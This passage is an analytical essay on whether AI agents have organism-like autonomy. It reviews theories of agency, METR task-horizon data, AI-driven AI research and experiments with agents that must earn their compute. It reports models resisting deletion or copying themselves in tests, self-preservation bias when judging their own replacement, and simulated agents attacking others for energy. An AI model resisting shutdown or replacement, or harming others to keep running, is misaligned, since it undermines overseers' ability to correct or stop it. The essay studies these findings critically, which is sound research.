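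The Nobles use the immune system to explain how choice works. When an unfamiliar microbe invades, immune cells greatly increase the mutation rate in a small region of their DNA that codes for antibodies. This produces many new antibodies, and the body uses any that fit the microbe well enough. The Nobles speculate that brains choose actions in a similar way, with random activity in nerve cells producing options that the brain compares with the problem. A choice could then be reasonable even though nobody could have predicted it.

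They compare this to poker rather than chess. A buffalo guesses which way a lion will turn, the lion guesses what the buffalo expects, and no rules limit what either may do. In their view, an entirely predictable or obedient AI is only a tool, and adding random numbers would not change that, because humans would have put them there.

Some AI systems already combine chance with selection. An LLM agent can write ten versions of a program, with random choices making each one different, then test them and keep the best. This is much simpler than the process the Nobles describe, which happens at every level from molecules to societies. People installed the random process, but that alone can't decide whether the system is autonomous, since immune cells didn't invent their mutation mechanism either but got it from evolution.

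Noble and Noble suggest in *Water, not silicon, has to be the basis of true AI* that AI with human-like intelligence would need computers based on liquid, preferably water. Their reason is that moving water molecules constantly jostle the contents of a cell, which provides an almost unlimited supply of random events, while atoms in a silicon crystal only vibrate in place.

Silicon devices have plenty of randomness, however. Heat makes the electrons in a circuit move erratically, and engineers use this noise to generate random numbers. An agent choosing at random among eight plans needs only three random bits. The Nobles have a stronger point about how organisms use randomness, since engineers design most circuits to suppress noise while cells use it throughout. But engineers could design circuits to use noise too.

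The connection between chance and responsibility is also uncertain. Bacteria use chance, but nobody holds them responsible for anything. Predictability doesn't rule out responsibility either. Noble and Noble describe a driver, John, who always stops at red lights, and he is surely responsible for how he drives. They point out that even John might eventually go through a red light if he concluded it was broken. This shows that he can respond to reasons, and doing so may not require chance.

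The Nobles think artificial agency would be difficult to create, but they don't claim it is impossible. They think success would remove the distinction between living and artificial things, and they want governments to regulate the research before anyone succeeds.

### Levin's alternative

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin treats "machine" and "agent" as proposals about how to deal with a system, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask which one something really is. Calling a clock a machine means proposing to change its behaviour by altering its parts. Someone can change what a thermostat does by resetting its target, without rewiring it. Dogs respond to training, and people respond to reasons. Levin places all of these on a "spectrum of persuadability".

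Researchers determine where a system belongs on the spectrum by testing which tools let them predict or influence it best. More than one description can be useful, since a surgeon repairing a hip can treat the body as a mechanical device while a psychotherapist can't. Levin denies that all descriptions are equally good, because a poor one will give poor results in the laboratory. He reports that treating cells as things with memories and goals has brought significant advantages so far.

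Levin also challenges people who say that living things are not machines. They often don't specify whether they mean the machines of the last century, those of today or anything that engineers could ever build. They don't explain why evolution could produce minds but engineers, who can use variation and selection as well as deliberate design, could not. And they would have trouble classifying a friendly, talkative alien that looked metallic and might have had designers. Levin largely accepts the narrower claim that life is unlike the machines people have made so far, but he expects it to be outdated soon.

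The alien is a problem for Soto and Sonnenschein, who rely on origin and materials. It is less of a problem for Jaeger, who could check whether the alien made and maintained its own parts. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (Levin, 2021) offers a framework for minds that combine evolved and engineered parts in any proportion. *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (Levin and Watson, 2025) points out that ordinary biochemical and electrical events carry out even the most impressive things cells do. So finding a mechanism inside a system doesn't show that the whole system lacks goals.

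Levin's approach may define agency too broadly. He says a heating engineer should think of thermostats as having "nano-goals". Premise 4 would then be as trivial as it is under the textbook definition of an agent. Jaeger has criticized Levin's framework in a blog post, "Why TAME is lame", which *Some philosophical implications of Michael Levin's new paradigm biology* (2024) describes as caustic.

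An experiment may show that treating a system as an agent helps people influence it, but not show whose goals the system serves. Sheffield gives the example of people in a dictatorship who all praise the leader, some sincerely and others out of fear. An LLM agent that resisted being switched off would raise the same doubt, since it might only be imitating stories about robots.

Levin could answer that experimenters can intervene as well as observe. Just as they could remove the secret police and see who still praises the leader, they could remove the people who maintain a machine and see what it repairs. Experiments can therefore distinguish organism-like autonomy from simpler goal-seeking, but only if they test how a system maintains itself as well as how easily people can influence it.

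### A factory left alone for a century

Suppose a company builds a robot factory on an empty coast to make water pumps. The factory has solar panels, a supply of ore and equipment for making every part it uses, including chips. The company goes bankrupt and everyone leaves, but the factory keeps making pumps and repairing itself for a hundred years. By then it has replaced all its original parts, and thousands of unused pumps fill the yard.

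None of these writers discusses this exact case, so the table gives their likely answers.

| Writers | When the factory's goals would be its own | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger | Not while ordinary computers run it, and perhaps only if it formed a closed loop from more flexible materials | He explicitly rejects the idea that a software-run factory builds itself, and the rest is inferred |
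| Soto and Sonnenschein | Probably never, because people designed it and it lacks the materials of life | Inferred from their general arguments |
| Noble and Noble | When it used chance at many levels to produce new responses and choose among them | Inferred from the condition they set for artificial agency |
| Levin | To a slight degree from the first day, and more so if experiments showed that methods such as training worked on it | Inferred from his remarks on thermostats and his spectrum |
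| Hossaini | Once it gathered its own energy and reproduced, so rebuilding one factory might not be enough | Inferred from the definition of a biological agent he uses |

The factory's goals can belong to different parties. If the bearings in its machine tools wear out and it can't replace them, the loop that sustains it will stop. Worn bearings are therefore bad for the factory itself, whether or not anyone is left to care. Engineers wrote the first repair program, but a bacterium didn't devise its own ways of repairing itself either, since evolution supplied them.

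Making pumps, by contrast, depends on the factory but does nothing to keep it going, so that goal still comes from the bankrupt company. If a mine further along the coast starts trading ore that the factory needs for pumps, making pumps becomes part of how the factory survives. It then serves a need of the factory's own, even though the activity and the program haven't changed.

Whether the goal is the factory's own also depends on how the factory controls its repairs. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' rule about built-in controllers, a factory that replaced every bearing on a schedule written a century earlier would be a doubtful agent. If steel ran short in year 60, a different factory might try several responses, find that stopping pump production left enough steel for its bearings, and change its program accordingly. It would then be regulating itself in response to its own condition,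 which is a much stronger reason to call the goal its own.

It is reasonable to credit the engineers with what the factory does on the first day, when it follows their plan and uses parts they provided. By year 100 the engineers are dead, the factory has made every part it contains, and it follows a rule that none of the engineers wrote. Soto and Sonnenschein might still credit the engineers with its decision to save steel, but that would be like crediting long-dead shepherds with a collie's decision to chase a particular sheep.

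## How present AI systems measure up

Nobody could leave an AI system of late 2026 alone for a century, like the factory on the coast. The system would fail when its computers started to break and nobody replaced them. But people do leave agents alone for days to write software or run experiments, and the agents now succeed at much harder work than they did two years ago.

### Task autonomy

METR measures how hard a task an AI agent can complete. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and it records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If t is the time a task takes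 a person and h is the horizon, the curve looks like this:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any b. If h were 27 hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which METR needed because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

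A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. For the same reason, the eight days that agents spent on an operating system don't give them an eight-day horizon. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance at every task near its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

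METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

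Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies show agents managing far shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's figures partly support him. Its agents complete slightly under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ. But he also calls present capabilities impressive, and he disagrees with METR about how much agents can do alone and how fast that is growing.

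### Language models and the three conditions for agency

A time horizon does not measure whether a system maintains itself or has norms of its own. The best available test for that comes from *Defining Agency*, which requires individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Xabier Barandiaran, who helped create the test, later applied it to language models with Lola Almendros. Their paper, *Transforming Agency* (2024), concludes that such models fail two of the conditions and partly fail the third.

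A language model isn't an individual in the required sense because people, not its own activity, produce it and keep it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware underneath. The hardware works the same way whatever it processes, and it stays intact when it processes nothing.

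The model doesn't meet the normativity requirement because it isn't precarious and doesn't set its own goals. Training adjusts it to reduce an error score that engineers chose and that is unrelated to anything the model needs. Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that a model can often find errors in its answer when asked, but doesn't detect them otherwise. They describe its output as "purpose-structured", meaning it has the form of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the training text.

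They judge present systems less severely on asymmetry. A model reacts to a prompt and has no internal state of its own from which to start anything. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly shapes the conditions under which it continues. They think this effect grows when engineers add memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other agents.

Not everyone accepts the test. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models easily count as agents. They reject that view as too liberal because it doesn't distinguish an action from any other machine output. It also makes self-maintenance irrelevant, as the textbook definition of an agent does.

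### Agents that remember and keep running

Some of these reasons apply to language models as people used them a few years ago. In 2022, a model learned during training and then stopped. GPT-3, for example, kept nothing from one request to the next. People could add lasting knowledge by training it further, but it couldn't add any itself while in use. It also had no way to maintain a goal over weeks of changing circumstances.

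An agent in late 2026 can keep files for months, consult them before acting and schedule its own later work. The adjustable numbers inside the model usually stay fixed while it runs, so its lasting memory is mostly text that it reads again. This changes how well the reasons apply:

| Reason for denying that a language model is an agent | Does it apply to an agent that remembers and keeps running? |
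|---|---|
| It has no lasting memory or state | No, because it saves notes and acts on them later |
| It acts only when someone prompts it | Only partly, because a timer or an alert can start a task |
| It doesn't notice its own mistakes | Only partly, because it can test its work and correct it |
| Its goals come from outside | Yes, although this doesn't settle whose goals they are |
| It isn't precarious | Yes, because its files survive when it stops |
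| Others produce and maintain it | Yes |

The second and third rows depend on what counts as part of the agent. The model alone needs a prompt for each step, including each step of checking, but an agent that includes the surrounding software prompts itself. It can also install a tool or change which alerts it receives, and so alter the conditions of its own interaction with its surroundings, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues meant by modulation. Such an agent comes close to meeting the asymmetry condition even if a person started it, since a bacterium also gets its start from a parent cell.

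The fourth row is weaker than it looks, because evolution and breeders gave animals many of their goals. It matters more whether a goal now serves something the system itself keeps going. An agent told to fix a company's website may work for weeks, through many steps nobody specified, without its existence depending on any of them. Experiments such as OpenLife try to create that dependence by making agents earn what they need to keep running.

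Memory may even make individuality harder to establish. Thousands of agents can share one model while keeping separate memory files, and copying those files can turn one agent into two. An agent can also switch to a newer model and keep its old files. An observer could call the model, the files or the running process the individual, but the condition was meant to exclude that kind of choice.

In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) mention newer agent systems such as OpenClaw and Claude CoWork but still describe language models as non-autonomous. They repeat the two reasons that have held up best, that people maintain these systems and that the training goal is external. They also write that interactions with language models don't happen without human engagement and prompting, which is true of most conversations but less true of an agent that runs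 continuously.

An agent could come closer to having norms of its own without any change to its hardware. Suppose it keeps notes about how to work, and its software deletes any note that goes unused for a month. A note that leads the agent to use it again will survive, much as a smoking habit does, and such notes could come to support one another. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a self-sustaining network of habits can ground agency, so they would have to consider this case on its merits. An ordinary memory file doesn't work this way, because an unused note lasts as long as one the agent reads every day. Even if the notes did form a network of habits, people would still maintain the machine that stored them.

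### A claim that present models partly qualify

In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues that present models are already "emergent agents". She begins from functionalism and lists five conditions for full agency: self-preservation, starting one's own actions, psychological continuity, responsiveness to reasons and a stable personality. The first two make up what she calls basic action.

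She thinks present models meet the condition of self-preservation to some degree, because some have tried to avoid modification or deletion in tests, even by trying to copy themselves elsewhere. In her view, most public models don't start their own actions, but only because engineers designed them to answer requests. She expects this limit to disappear as companies connect models to systems that run continuously.

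Sekatskaya's claim about starting actions fits the agents described above, but she uses "self-preservation" differently from theories of organism-like autonomy. In her account, a system values its own preservation if its internal states lead it to act in ways that require it to continue as it is. She explains this mainly by the system's other goals, since a model with a future goal has a reason to still exist then. In a bacterium, the goals depend on self-preservation instead, and sugar is worth swimming towards because the bacterium needs to keep itself going. A model whose only goal was to finish a job would have no reason to preserve itself afterwards, while a bacterium has to keep rebuilding its membrane.

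A model that resists deletion is also protecting a different kind of thing from a system that maintains itself. The model's files stay as they are unless someone changes them, so they need little upkeep from moment to moment. The model could resist deletion very cleverly without repairing anything. Sekatskaya acknowledges the objection that models behave this way only in very specific circumstances, and replies that it is enough that they sometimes do. Such behaviour may be goal-directed to some extent, but it doesn't show that the model maintains itself.

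Sekatskaya's better point is that animals had to find food and avoid predators before any of them could reason, while language models can analyse reasons at length yet remain entirely passive. This supports López-Díaz and Gershenson's claim that such abilities don't form a single ladder. It also means that a model's skill at reasoning doesn't imply that it has the simpler abilities of a bacterium.

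### AI in AI research

Premise 3 requires a system's processes to build on their own results, and AI systems now help make their successors. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's warning that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company hadn't achieved the speedup by increasing its training compute faster than before.

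Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, again with high uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make a whole company equally fast. The two figures can both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast:

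```
1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0
```

METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary, one of its conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

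Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who objected that the public version "is missing too much". METR also said its estimate might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

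Anthropic had published its own estimate in September. Using ratings by its own models, it calculated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is consistent with METR's account because people supervised that work, and leading work under supervision requires less autonomy than doing it alone.

In OpenAI's November figures, agents working without help succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

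### The loop from one model to the next

Better models do more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three stages to ask whether it could keep accelerating if the supply of computing power stayed the same:

```
better models → more research labour → more total research effort → better models
```

Davidson thinks recent evidence makes the first stage much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because research also needs experiments, which need chips. A laboratory with ten times as many researchers might just have a longer queue for its computers. He takes the recent doubling as evidence against strong versions of this limit but thinks it could still appear later. On the third stage, he suspects that the same amount of effort now produces somewhat more progress.

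His question assumes that the chips are already there and keep working. To judge whether the loop sustains itself, one has to include the steps that supply and maintain them:

| Step | What AI systems do | What people and outside suppliers do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Write code and carry out many of the shorter tasks | Choose directions, supervise, and make the most important contributions |
| Chips | Help engineers with design and software | Mine and refine materials, build the factories and make the chips |
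| Data centre | Move work away from faulty machines | Construct the building, supply electricity and replace parts |
| Training | Monitor runs and sometimes launch them | Decide what to train, for what purpose and at what cost |
| Next model | Help to test it | Decide whether to use it, sell it or discard it |

The research and training rows show compounding, because when agents help to train a better model, the next round of research starts with better agents. Writing an operating system did not make the agents more capable. The compounding in research and training is stronger evidence for premise 3 than the replicators in *Computational Life*, which mostly got better at copying.

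But premise 3 is about growth in the organization that keeps the system going, and most of that organization is in the last column. A new model can be twice as good at research without taking over any step in the supply of chips or power. Taking over that supply would require self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain themselves and multiply without human labour.

The loop also improves a series of models without maintaining any one of them. The company may retire the old model as soon as the new one works. Bacteria also die while their descendants continue, so replacement alone doesn't rule out autonomy. But each new bacterium builds its own parts, whereas a new model gets its chips, power and training run from the company.

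### Training on a model's own output

A model could also build on its own results more directly, by learning from text it has generated. Whether this makes the model better or worse depends largely on whether anything selects the good output.

When each model trains only on a sample of the previous model's output, rare things tend to disappear unless something selects for them. A very simple model might learn only how often each word occurs. If one word makes up 1 in 1,000 of the words it produces, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 words, the chance that the sample doesn't contain that word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. No later model can then learn the word, because it will never appear in their training data. After ten rounds, the chance that the word has disappeared is about 84%. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse. Fresh human text in each round would bring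 the word back.

Selection can reverse the result. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in five. If it makes ten attempts at each problem, at least one will be right about 89% of the time:

```
1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89
```

A model that solves only 20% of a set of problems on a single try can train on correct solutions to 89% of them if it makes repeated attempts and a checker discards the wrong answers. The model produces all the solutions it trains on, but the checker adds information about which attempts are correct.

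Developers use several versions of this idea. Barandiaran and Almendros describe one in which people label steps of reasoning as right or wrong, a second model learns from those labels to grade steps, and its grades are used to train the first model. In another version, the model produces several answers to the same question and is rewarded according to how they compare. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its R1 model and also generated about 800,000 examples of reasoning to train smaller models, around ten times as many as in an earlier collection that people had labelled step by step.

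The need for a checker may help explain why progress is uneven. Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can run a program or verify a proof. They still do poorly at tasks such as choosing a good research direction or designing a useful test, which are much harder to check automatically.

Training of this kind meets some of the requirements that were hard for self-sustaining chemical networks to meet. It produces many variants, keeps the useful ones and passes their effects on to the next version. However, the checker determines which variants count as useful, and people have generally chosen the checker to get better answers. In a population of bacteria, a variant spreads because it survives and reproduces better. A model that learned to solve harder equations would do well in training even if solving them did nothing to keep it running.

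### Why copying files is not self-production

A program can also multiply by copying its files to another computer. This looks like reproduction, and a copied AI model would have all the abilities of the original. But copying produces only a small part of what the second system needs.

A program that copies its files does the copier's job in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, but not the constructor's. The new files do nothing until they run on a computer, which the program didn't build. Similarly, a bacterium that only copied its DNA would still be one bacterium, with two sets of genes.

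When a program copies itself to another computer, it takes over a finished machine that already does everything the program needs, and no new computer is made. The program is therefore more like a virus taking over a cell than a bacterium living in a pond, and the computer is more than just its environment.

Copying can help a program last, since a program stored on a thousand disks survives the failure of any one of them. This is a narrow form of self-maintenance, comparable to the way a flame helps supply itself with oxygen. The program could keep copying itself to new disks as long as people kept making them. If they stopped, the copies would disappear as the last disks wore out.

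### Whether "almost no autonomy" is a fair description

AI agents finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days, and they do part of the research that produces their successors, so "almost no autonomy" is wrong as a description of their task autonomy. They still need people for much of the work that requires judgement, so "limited autonomy" would be fair in some jobs. But someone who took "almost no autonomy" literally might give an agent access to important systems and see no reason to monitor it.

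The phrase is fair as a description of organism-like autonomy. Present agents don't produce or replace the machines they depend on, and in ordinary operation their goals don't come from a need to stay in existence. Between March 2025 and November 2026, their longest time horizon rose from about one hour to 27 hours, but they still made or repaired practically none of their own hardware.

Present AI agents are still only almost autonomous in the way organisms are. They can restart failed software, correct their own work and change how they deal with their surroundings, which are abilities of the kind such autonomy would require. But they mostly use these abilities on jobs that people have set. If agents also used them to keep their own machines running, that description would have to change, even if the agents became no better at research or programming.

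## Experiments with AI agents that must earn their survival

An AI agent needs computing time to run, and somebody has to pay for it. Making the agent earn that money is one way to give it a stake in its own upkeep. Atsushi Masumori, Takashi Ikegami and their colleagues in Japan have tried this more than once since 2022.

Their earliest version didn't use language models. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes small programs on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs programs for a fee. Each program draws a coloured, tree-like picture from its "genome" and sells digital certificates for the picture. When it has saved enough of the network's currency, it copies itself with small changes to the genome. Programs whose pictures people like earn more and make more copies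 of themselves. In a 2022 trial, the population reached 225.

The trial ran on a test network, where the currency is worthless, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay real money for the pictures. The copies also get most of their working code from a shared program that none of them maintains. Because a program on Ethereum can't start its own actions, the team had it pay any outsider who triggers it slightly more than the triggering costs. Outsiders therefore control when the program runs, but not what it does.

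### OpenLife

OpenLife uses LLM agents instead. The software wakes each agent at regular intervals, and since the model remembers nothing from one session to the next, the agent's continuity depends on its files. Masumori and colleagues describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. The software wakes the agent and adds its files to the text the model reads. The files cover who the agent is and how it should act.
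2. The agent does something, such as writing an essay or messaging another agent.
3. Background programs break the record of the session into short statements and link them in a network. A language model judges which statements are related, and how strongly.
4. These programs look for lessons that recur across several episodes and propose changes to the files. The agent can adopt or ignore them.
5. The revised files shape the next session.

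Every call to the model costs money, and an agent that uses up its budget counts as dead. The team ran six agents for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, without assigning them tasks. Two used Anthropic's Claude, two used Google's Gemini, one used OpenAI's GPT, and one used a smaller model on a local machine.

The first agent nearly ran out of money because the software woke it every five minutes, and each time it found nothing to do and went back to sleep. These wake-ups used 85% of its budget, by the agent's own account in sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026). After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its identity file around a greeting: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." The researchers later let agents set the interval themselves.

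This loop is the part of OpenLife that most resembles self-production, because each session produces some of the text that shapes the next one. But the loop renews only text, and the model and the computers would run just as well if the files were empty.

### What the agents did and earned

The agents talked to one another and to people on the chat service Discord, where they posted about 10,500 messages. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as self-started if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. In the first weeks almost all the messages were replies, but later most were self-started. This method can overcount self-started messages, since it includes late replies.

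The agents also grew more distinct. The researchers converted what each agent wrote into lists of numbers that represent its content, then calculated a silhouette score, which compares two distances:

```
a = average distance from a text to the same agent's other texts
b = average distance from it to the texts of the most similar other agent
score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)
```

If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. If the agents all write about the same things, a and b are nearly equal and the score is close to 0. The average score for text that agents produced without being messaged rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. The average for conversation remained near zero. The different underlying models might explain why the agents differed at all, but they don't easily explain the rise. Accumulated memory is a more likely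 cause, because an agent whose notes are about music will tend to keep writing about music. One agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces.

None of this paid the bills. Each agent began with $600, and none earned enough to keep going once that was gone. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, which Masumori and colleagues report as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own. At the rate of the allowance, the sale paid for eight hours:

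```
$5 ÷ $15 per day = 1/3 of a day = 8 hours
```

To cover the allowance, sami would have had to sell three books a day. The agent, blogging as samiopenlife, counted eleven sales by mid-August, worth $55, in *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*. If the allowance was still $15 a day, those sales covered about 6% of it over the two months since the first sale. One reader had bought the first three volumes, about one a month, according to samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (2026). The agent also acknowledged that Masumori had set up the files, payments and shop for the fourth volume.

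Sami's figures don't always match the researchers'. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, gives a budget of $30 a day. At that rate, a $5 sale would pay for only four hours. It also mentions a $50 contract in the second week for building a bot, which would make the book sale sami's second income. The $2,370 in the title is 79 times $30, so it probably isn't a record of actual spending.

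Even an agent that earned enough to cover its whole allowance would only be paying for its upkeep, and people would still do the maintenance, as in the staffed data centre.

### How much the experiment can show

Masumori and colleagues call OpenLife a proof of concept and acknowledge its confounds. The most serious is a change to the agents' instructions in late April. The original instructions described each agent as an assistant and discouraged it from trying to preserve itself. The researchers removed that wording and described the agents as living things instead. Self-started activity then rose steeply, and the researchers accept that the new wording plausibly caused much of the rise. A language model told that it is alive will tend to write as a living thing would, whether or not it has a budget.

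People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The researchers regard this help as part of their method, because the internet is built for humans and people have to provide what the agents' environment lacks. This is a reasonable way to find out what agents need, but we don't know how long an agent would have lasted without the help.

The team changed the system during the run by adding memory tools, sensors and background programs. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial life experiment, and several discussed the research. Some of their reflections on survival may therefore echo what the researchers were looking for.

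The basic income kept the experiment going, but it also removed the threat the experiment relied on, because an agent could now survive without earning anything.

A separate experiment suggests that agents can start activities on their own without such a threat. 24tv.ua's *ШІ лишили на віртуальному острові без завдань і правил* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 13 agents called Eko on virtual islands for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents soon began exploring and building things with blocks. Six discovered that a block flies further if they let go of it during a jump, which the designers hadn't planned. To find out what a budget adds, researchers would need to compare agents with the same instructions and tools, only some of which can run out of money.

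### Agents under scarcity

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used a simulation, which allowed more control over conditions. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid and lost 2 units of energy at each step if they moved and 1 if they stayed still. Finding an energy source gave them 50 units, and reproducing used 150. They could also share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that they would die if their energy ran out.

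When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. The researchers then tested eight models in two harsher situations. In the first, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. They repeated this test with an added sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In the second, they told an agent to fetch treasure, either by a safe path or across poison that the instructions described as deadly.

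| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for treasure by the safe path | Went for treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
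| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials of each kind. GPT-4o would then have dropped from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

The results in the table don't fit very well with Masumori and Ikegami's conclusions that the models have survival instincts and that larger models are more aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83% of trials. A general drive for self-preservation should show up in both tests, and only GPT-4o clearly fits that pattern. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers class as larger models, never attacked.

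Avoiding poison is also ambiguous. An agent that dies on the way can't bring back any treasure, so turning around may be a sensible response to a badly designed task.

### A learned pattern or a norm of the agent's own

Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. Other findings support this. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and prompts with explicit constraints reduced it in most. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short written answers that argued against shutdown. The models then did the same in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. Text alone can therefore produce the behaviour in a system that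 has never had to sustain itself.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tested whether models favor the system whose role they are playing. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing an AI system with one that scores slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as its proposed replacement. A model showed self-preservation bias if it voted to keep the old system when playing the old one and to replace it when playing the new one.

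Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4. The same model argued for both sides, so it was defending whichever role the prompt gave it, and its answers had no consequences for the model itself. A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used the names and scores of real models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse results.

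A model could learn self-preservation from people and still have it as a norm of its own, just as a border collie's urge to herd is its own even though people bred it. For the model, this depends on whether the behaviour now responds to what keeps the agent running or only to words about death.

An experiment could use misleading names to test whether an agent is following a pattern from human text or regulating itself by its real condition. Suppose the agent has two counters and isn't told what either does. One is called "life energy" and does nothing. The other has a dull name such as "column F", and whenever it runs low, the software deletes some of the agent's notes and shortens its next session. An agent following the pattern should protect its life energy, while one regulating itself should gradually switch from protecting life energy to protecting column F. The researchers could then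 swap the counters' effects and see whether the agent switches too.

The losses have to be partial because an agent can't learn from its own death. A version with a population of agents could let some die if the survivors passed their files on to new agents.

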